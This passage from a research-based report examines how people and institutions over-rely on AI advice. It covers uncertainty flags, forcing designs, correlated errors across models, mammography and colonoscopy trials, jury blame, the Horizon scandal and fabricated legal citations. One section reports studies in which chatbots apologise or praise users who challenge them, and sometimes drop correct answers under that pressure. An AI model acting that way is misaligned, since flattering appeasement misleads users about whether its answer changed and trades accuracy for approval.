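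The second improvement matters more for calibrated deference. In a hypothetical example, an LLM gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. It flags 30 of the 100 answers as doubtful, and 20 of those are wrong. A user who looks up the flagged answers catches 20 mistakes and checks 10 right answers. If the LLM instead flagged all 100 answers the same way, a user who looked up 30 at random would catch about nine mistakes and check about 21 right answers.

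However, Steyvers and colleagues measured what people believed about each answer, not whether they replaced their own answer with it. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. The improvement would probably be smaller on everyday questions, where a model has less uncertainty to express.

Studies of behaviour have mixed results. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." make people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depends on the wording. *PaperTrail* describes an experiment in which marking individual uncertain words also reduced over-reliance, but people took longer and did not reliably get better at choosing between good and bad advice.

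*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting errors, perhaps because they assumed the unmarked words were reliable. When the connections between parts of an answer were marked as uncertain, people clicked fewer sources and ran fewer web searches. They seemed to rely on the AI's stated uncertainty instead of checking, which would be a mistake wherever the AI is confidently wrong.

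### Making people stop and think

Designers can also add features that make people think before they accept an answer. Researchers call these features cognitive forcing functions. The term comes from medicine, where one example is a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

The best-known test of forcing designs for AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021). In the study, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of the meals. Ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose an ingredient before seeing it.

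When the AI was wrong, people picked the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the forcing ones. Their accuracy on those meals was 8% and 27%, respectively, compared with 49% for people without AI. Across all meals, accuracy was 56% with the ordinary designs and 57% with the forcing ones.

Accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy stayed almost the same, so it must have fallen on the other meals, from about 72% to 67%. The forcing designs therefore reduced reliance on both right and wrong advice, but reduced it more on wrong advice. Whether that helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it had been wrong on one meal in ten instead of one in four, and people had behaved the same way, the forcing designs would have lowered overall accuracy by two or three points.

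LLMs often produce long documents, which give people more to check than the name of an ingredient. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of an app. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

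People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, significantly fewer than people who answered the "what if" question, who accepted the most. Neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise. The exercises also didn't significantly change how often people rejected sound drafts.

The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues isn't good evidence that either exercise reduces over-reliance, because its raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions. They conclude that looking for assumptions is the most effective way to reduce over-reliance. But after they adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with people who did no exercise.

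Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, although it was associated with the most over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues similarly found that people who liked and trusted a design more did worse when its AI was wrong.

In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true and could ask for advice in one of eight styles. Accuracy rose most with step-by-step explanations and direct statements of the key evidence, but here too people preferred something else, advice that offered related, somewhat tangential context. The researchers used only five claims for each style, so some styles may have had easier claims. Still, a company that chose between designs by asking users which they liked could easily pick one that makes them worse at spotting mistakes.

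### Money, feedback and training

Forcing people to pause gives them time to check the AI's advice but doesn't motivate them to do it. Shaw and Nave paid participants for right answers and told them immediately when they were wrong, and the share of wrong advice they rejected roughly doubled. These participants all got both the money and the feedback, so we can't tell which one worked, though money alone did little in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments.

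Feedback can teach people how often an AI is wrong or which kinds of cases it gets wrong. A doctor who learns only that an AI is wrong one time in ten can't tell which of its answers to doubt. She may follow it less on every case, as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did when they abandoned a forecasting model that was better than they were. If she learns that most of its mistakes involve children's doses, she can check those and accept the rest. Finding that pattern requires sorting many outcomes by type of case, which a hospital could do much faster than she could from her own patients.

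Knowing a subject seems to help people judge AI answers about it. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), undergraduates who knew more about programming were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting misleading ones. The study compared students who already differed in programming knowledge, so it doesn't show that a programming course would have the same effect. Students who relied on AI too much were somewhat aware of it, but their awareness accounted for only about 13% of the variation in overreliance (r = 0.355).

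Training people to use AI is a less certain remedy. Qazi and colleagues couldn't test its effect because all the doctors in their trial had taken the same course.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had sixty participants rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The participants then learned either general prompting skills or how to avoid prompts that lead an AI to agree with them, and did another ranking task. After the training, the AI copied fewer of their mistakes and gave better advice, but some of their errors still spread through the conversation. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

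The training improved the AI's advice by changing what people typed. The JudgeGPT course in Pakistan also changed what its users asked. Those users were judges, professionals doing real work, unlike nearly everyone else in these studies.

### What the AI does when a user disagrees

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer may tell it the answer is wrong and see whether it changes the answer. This check is useful only if the chatbot changes wrong answers more often than right ones.

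*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* tested 14 models with simulated users who challenged their answers, sometimes mildly and sometimes with lines such as "That's completely false." The models kept their original claim in 65% of 32,340 replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%. But in 85% of replies they apologised, praised the challenge or otherwise took the user's side.

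Users therefore can't reliably tell from a chatbot's politeness whether its answer has changed. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those repeated the original claim. Someone who reads "I apologise" and skims the rest may think the chatbot has corrected itself. The researchers studied only the models' replies, so they don't know how many people would make this mistake.

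GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in about 40%. On the factual questions, about 96% of the first answers were right and the challenges offered no evidence, so a model that dropped its answer was nearly always making a mistake. The study had too few wrong first answers to show how much more readily models drop a wrong answer than a right one.

Even a model that gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones could mislead people. Suppose it answers 96 of 100 questions correctly and, when a user challenges every answer, drops 15% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones. It would drop about 14 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so a user who assumed the dropped answers were wrong would be mistaken more than four times in five. In an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues, which the paper cites, models reversed their answers about 46%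 of the time when asked "Are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

Models also responded to challenges by referring users to someone else, such as a doctor or lawyer. They did this in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice, but in only 6% of replies about facts. A referral could protect a patient from a bad recommendation or delay her in acting on a good one. The study counted referrals only after the simulated user had objected, and a patient who believes the first answer has no reason to object.

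## Whether institutions still catch errors once they rely on AI

When a person accepts a wrong answer from an AI, someone else may still catch it. At a hospital, a second radiologist may read the same scan. In court, the opposing lawyer may look up a cited case, and at a newspaper, an editor may phone a source. But a second check catches a mistake only if the second person doesn't make it too. If they consult the same AI, both may make its mistakes.

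### Two readers and one AI

Suppose two radiologists each miss 10% of the cancers on a set of mammograms, and their misses are independent. Each catches 90% of the cancers the other misses, so together they miss only 1%.

Their hospital then gives both of them the same AI, which misses 5% of cancers. When the AI correctly marks a cancer, each radiologist misses it 2% of the time. When the AI wrongly gives the all-clear, each radiologist accepts that verdict 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, she looks for herself and misses 10% of the cancers, as before. She therefore misses 82% of the cancers that the AI misses (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1).

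| Of 1,000 cancers | Each radiologist misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 that the AI misses | 41 | 33.6 |
| 950 that the AI marks | 19 | 0.4 |
| Total with AI | 60 | 34 |
| Total without AI | 100 | 10 |

Each radiologist now misses 6% of cancers instead of 10%, but the share that both miss has risen from 1% to about 3.4%. A hospital that tested its radiologists one at a time would see the improvement but not the increase in cancers that both miss.

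The two radiologists would do better with the AI than without it if either the AI missed fewer than about 1.4% of cancers or they accepted its false all-clears less than about 38% of the time. The hospital could also give the AI to only one of them. If the other radiologist's misses are unrelated to the AI's, the two together would miss 0.6% of cancers (6% × 10%), fewer than if both used the AI or neither did.

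Real radiologists' errors are less independent than this even without AI, because a faint cancer is hard for everyone to see. An AI therefore has less room to reduce their independence, and it may even increase it if it detects things that radiologists tend to overlook.

### Different models, same mistakes

An obvious precaution is to check one AI's answer with another company's AI. To test how much protection this gives, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 LLMs to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

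Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Two accurate models can still be safer together than two poor ones because they make fewer errors, but those errors are harder to catch by comparing the models' answers.

Some of the overlap may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option can mislead people as well as models, and if the answer key is wrong, the models may give the same answer because it is correct.

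*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made unrelated errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

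At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often didn't select the correct answer. A lawyer who asks several chatbots should therefore give more weight to disagreement, which means that at least one is wrong, than to agreement.

Shared errors also affect organisations that use one AI to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model gave weaker models too much credit because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

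They also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen LLM to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked people at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of these applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would turn down. But an applicant whom one LLM misjudges can't count on the next employer's LLM to correct the mistake.

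### The Swedish screening trial

Breast screening is a good place to look for the problem in the two-reader example, because European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the large Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to standard screening or to screening with Transpara, a mammogram-reading AI that is not an LLM.

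The table combines their results with earlier counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and figures from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
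| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, without significantly more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are the best available sign of what screening missed. These were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial gives good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers, though it doesn't show that fewer were missed.

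The AI did not replace the radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the human checks that remained:

- At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and two read those to which the AI gave its highest risk score, about a tenth of the total.
- Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read mammograms alone.
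- Radiologists first read each mammogram without the AI's marks on suspicious areas, then looked at the marks.
- Radiologists decided which women to call back, and could take a difficult case to a meeting where two of them judged it together.

Unlike in the invented example, the AI was mainly used to decide when a second radiologist was worth having, and radiologists formed an impression before they saw its marks. These differences probably helped, but the radiologists saw the overall risk score from the beginning, so a low score could have made them less careful.

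The check that the AI partly replaced was also weaker than two independent readings, because in this part of Sweden the second radiologist normally sees what the first one decided. The trial kept this practice in both groups. If second readers often went along with the first, removing many of them would have weakened the check only a little.

Only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group, so standard screening would not have failed all the women whose cancers make up the 76 extra. It might have found some of the other cancers in a later round, and some might never have caused harm. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers. Harmless cancers could also affect the comparison of 80.5% with 73.8%, because finding one raises the percentage as much as finding a deadly cancer.

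Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the AI and the radiologists more separate. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's results when they read the mammograms. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in this study, one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with a 95% interval from no difference to 9% more. This setup is close to the invented example's option of giving the AI to only one reader.

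These results apply to a narrow system that researchers had tested on the task beforehand. They don't show that a hospital could safely drop a second opinion because its doctors can ask an LLM. Even in mammography, a hospital can expect the same results only if it keeps the same checks. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening. A region short of staff might be tempted to let less experienced radiologists read alone.

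### Whether doctors learn from what happens to patients

If nobody catches an AI's error at the time, whether the patient recovers may reveal it later. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 physicians to test whether doctors learn from such evidence.

Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as hardly sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

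| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Hardly sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Drug works: effectiveness rating (0–100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Drug useless: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Drug useless: effectiveness rating (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians were more likely to treat patients when the AI recommended it, and came to believe that the drug worked better for those patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

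Of the 223 physicians, only the 105 in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability, giving it 3.65 out of 5 on average. They rated it only once, at the end, so the experiments don't show whether their confidence in it changed. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable didn't follow its labels significantly more.

In the first experiment, a physician who suspected that the labels were worthless could not have been sure. A typical physician treated about 27 patients who had one label and 17 who had the other. With numbers that small, the two recovery rates would differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance. The mistake about the useless drug is harder to excuse, because the physicians could see that untreated patients recovered just as often.

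The labels might have had the same effect if they had come from a person. In an earlier version with members of the public, Vinas and colleagues did not emphasise that an AI had made the classification, and people made the same mistakes. The physicians also knew nothing about the patients except the label, while a doctor in practice would have a medical history to compare it with.

A hospital could learn much more than any one doctor. If it had combined the records of all 105 physicians, it would have had about 2,800 treated patients with one label and 1,750 with the other. The two groups' recovery rates would probably have been within three percentage points of each other, and the labels would have looked useless. But the hospital could make this comparison only if it recorded the AI's prediction next to the outcome. It would also need some doctors to disregard the AI's prediction and treat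 "hardly sensitive" patients, because otherwise nobody could have discovered that the drug worked just as well for them.

Hospitals don't always run such tests. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use when outside researchers tested it. The model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher risk score than one who didn't only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Routine use had not exposed the problem.

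### Whether doctors get worse without the AI

A doctor can't correct an AI's mistakes if she has lost the ability to do the work herself. This worry is about deskilling, in which experienced people lose a skill, rather than about students who copy answers and may never acquire one.

The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish clinics introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how the same 19 doctors did without it. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648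 examinations they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI and had no comparison clinics without AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have affected the results. The later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. However, they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, so they couldn't rule out other differences between the earlier and later patients.

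The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. If the doctors did miss more growths, they seem to have missed mainly less dangerous ones, though advanced adenomas were too rare for this to be certain.

Doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience are also unlikely to forget how to find adenomas within a few months. A change of habit seems more likely. A published reply to the study cites eye-tracking research in which doctors moved their eyes less during examinations with AI, as if waiting for it to point something out. A doctor who got used to waiting might keep doing it when the AI was off.

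van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another reply, suggest that doctors practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They don't consider this harmful as long as hospitals keep up the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. They recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues answered that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not to settle the question.

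A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
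| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. But for the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the change in odds allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, not much smaller than the fall in Poland. The AI also didn't help these doctors while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

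The two studies also used different AI systems and counted different growths, so both results may be right. An editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's findings reassuring too.

If deskilling occurs, it would make AI look better than it is. A hospital that compares examinations with and without AI after its doctors have got used to the AI would count any decline in their unaided work as a benefit of the AI. Budzyń and colleagues warn that this could have exaggerated the results of randomised trials. It could in principle have happened in the Swedish screening trial, where the same radiologists read mammograms with AI in some sessions and without it in others. To avoid this, researchers can compare doctors who use AI with doctors who have never used it.

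### Who gets the blame for disagreeing

Even a radiologist who has kept her skills may hesitate to overrule an AI if a jury could later hold it against her. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked US adults to act as jurors in an invented malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient.

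| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Mock jurors judged a radiologist who made the same mistake in every version of a case. They blamed her more often if she had contradicted an AI that was right, but they did not clearly blame her less often if the AI had made the mistake too.

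This gives radiologists different incentives for the two kinds of AI error. If the AI gives an all-clear, a radiologist still has a legal reason to look carefully, because she may be blamed for a missed cancer whatever the AI found. If the AI flags something she thinks is harmless, she has a legal reason to order another test, because the patient could sue if she dismissed it and it turned out to be cancer. Fear of juries could therefore make radiologists accept too many of an AI's false alarms without making them accept its false all-clears.

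Giving jurors better information may help. In the brain case, fewer sided with the patient when they learned how often the AI's alarms were false. Real jurors would also hear from expert witnesses and discuss the case, which might weaken the effect of the AI's finding.

### When a court believes the computer

In the British Post Office scandal, an institution believed ordinary accounting software over the people running its branches. From 1999, local post offices used a system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu. It often showed money missing from a branch, and the Post Office held the person running the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds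 of the convictions at once.

The auditors, investigators, prosecutors and judges in the case all relied on Horizon's records, so they weren't independent checks, much like two radiologists using the same AI. Hundreds of similar complaints from unconnected people would have been strong evidence of a fault if someone had considered them together. Instead, the Post Office told many of the accused that nobody else was having problems.

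The law made it harder to challenge the records. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before using its output as evidence. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A person running a village post office had little chance of finding that evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults.

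In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing this rule. It suggested excluding everyday digital evidence, such as text messages and photographs, from any change, because requiring proof that every phone works would slow down many trials.

The old requirement would not have solved the problem of false LLM output either. Horizon gave false figures because it had faults, but an LLM can invent a court case while working as its makers expect. Proof that the software was running properly would therefore be little evidence that its answer was true. A court would need to know how often the system is wrong on questions like the one in dispute, and the other side would need access to the test results.

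### False records that stay in the files

A false statement can also survive after a court has exposed it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge attached one of ChatGPT's invented decisions to his own opinion, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then copied in the full text of the invented decision and added links to the cases it cited, which led to other fakes. Within a few days both companies had replaced the text with an image that can't be searched or linked.

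Lexis and Westlaw now put a warning above any decision that discusses suspected fabrications. They also try not to link the false citations, but have sometimes linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation. On 5 June 2026, Lexis had warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, while Charlotin's database listed 1,058 US decisions at the start of that month. Some decisions may therefore lack a warning, although the three collections don't cover exactly the same courts.

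The warnings seem to have worked for the invented decision in *Mata*. Only one other court has cited it, in a case about disciplining a lawyer for using fabrications.

But a database can add a warning only after someone notices the problem. If a judge unknowingly relies on an invented case, the decision goes into the database like any other. A lawyer or LLM that later searches the database for the invented case would find a real court citing it, and might cite that court in turn. Each new citation would make the invented case look better established, and only someone who tried to open the original would discover that it didn't exist. An invented quotation in a newspaper's archive could spread the same way if nobody complained when it first appeared.

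Appeals are supposed to correct mistakes that a trial court misses. The appeal rate in Pakistan hardly changed after judges got JudgeGPT, but the error rate may still have changed, because an error leads to an appeal only if the losing side notices it, has the money to fight it and thinks a higher court will agree.

Suppose a court makes 100 wrong decisions in every 1,000. The losing side notices half of these errors and appeals a fifth of those it notices, which produces 10 appeals. The court then adopts an AI that doubles the number of wrong decisions to 200 but explains them so fluently that the losing side notices only a quarter of them. That is still 50 noticed errors and 10 appeals, so the court's appeal statistics would look the same even though it was making twice as many mistakes.

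The share of appeals that succeed has a similar weakness, because it covers only the cases that someone chose to appeal. It would be even less informative if the higher court used the same AI and found the same faulty reasoning convincing. A court could get a better estimate by randomly sampling finished cases, appealed or not, and asking judges who haven't seen the AI's draft or the original decision to decide them again.
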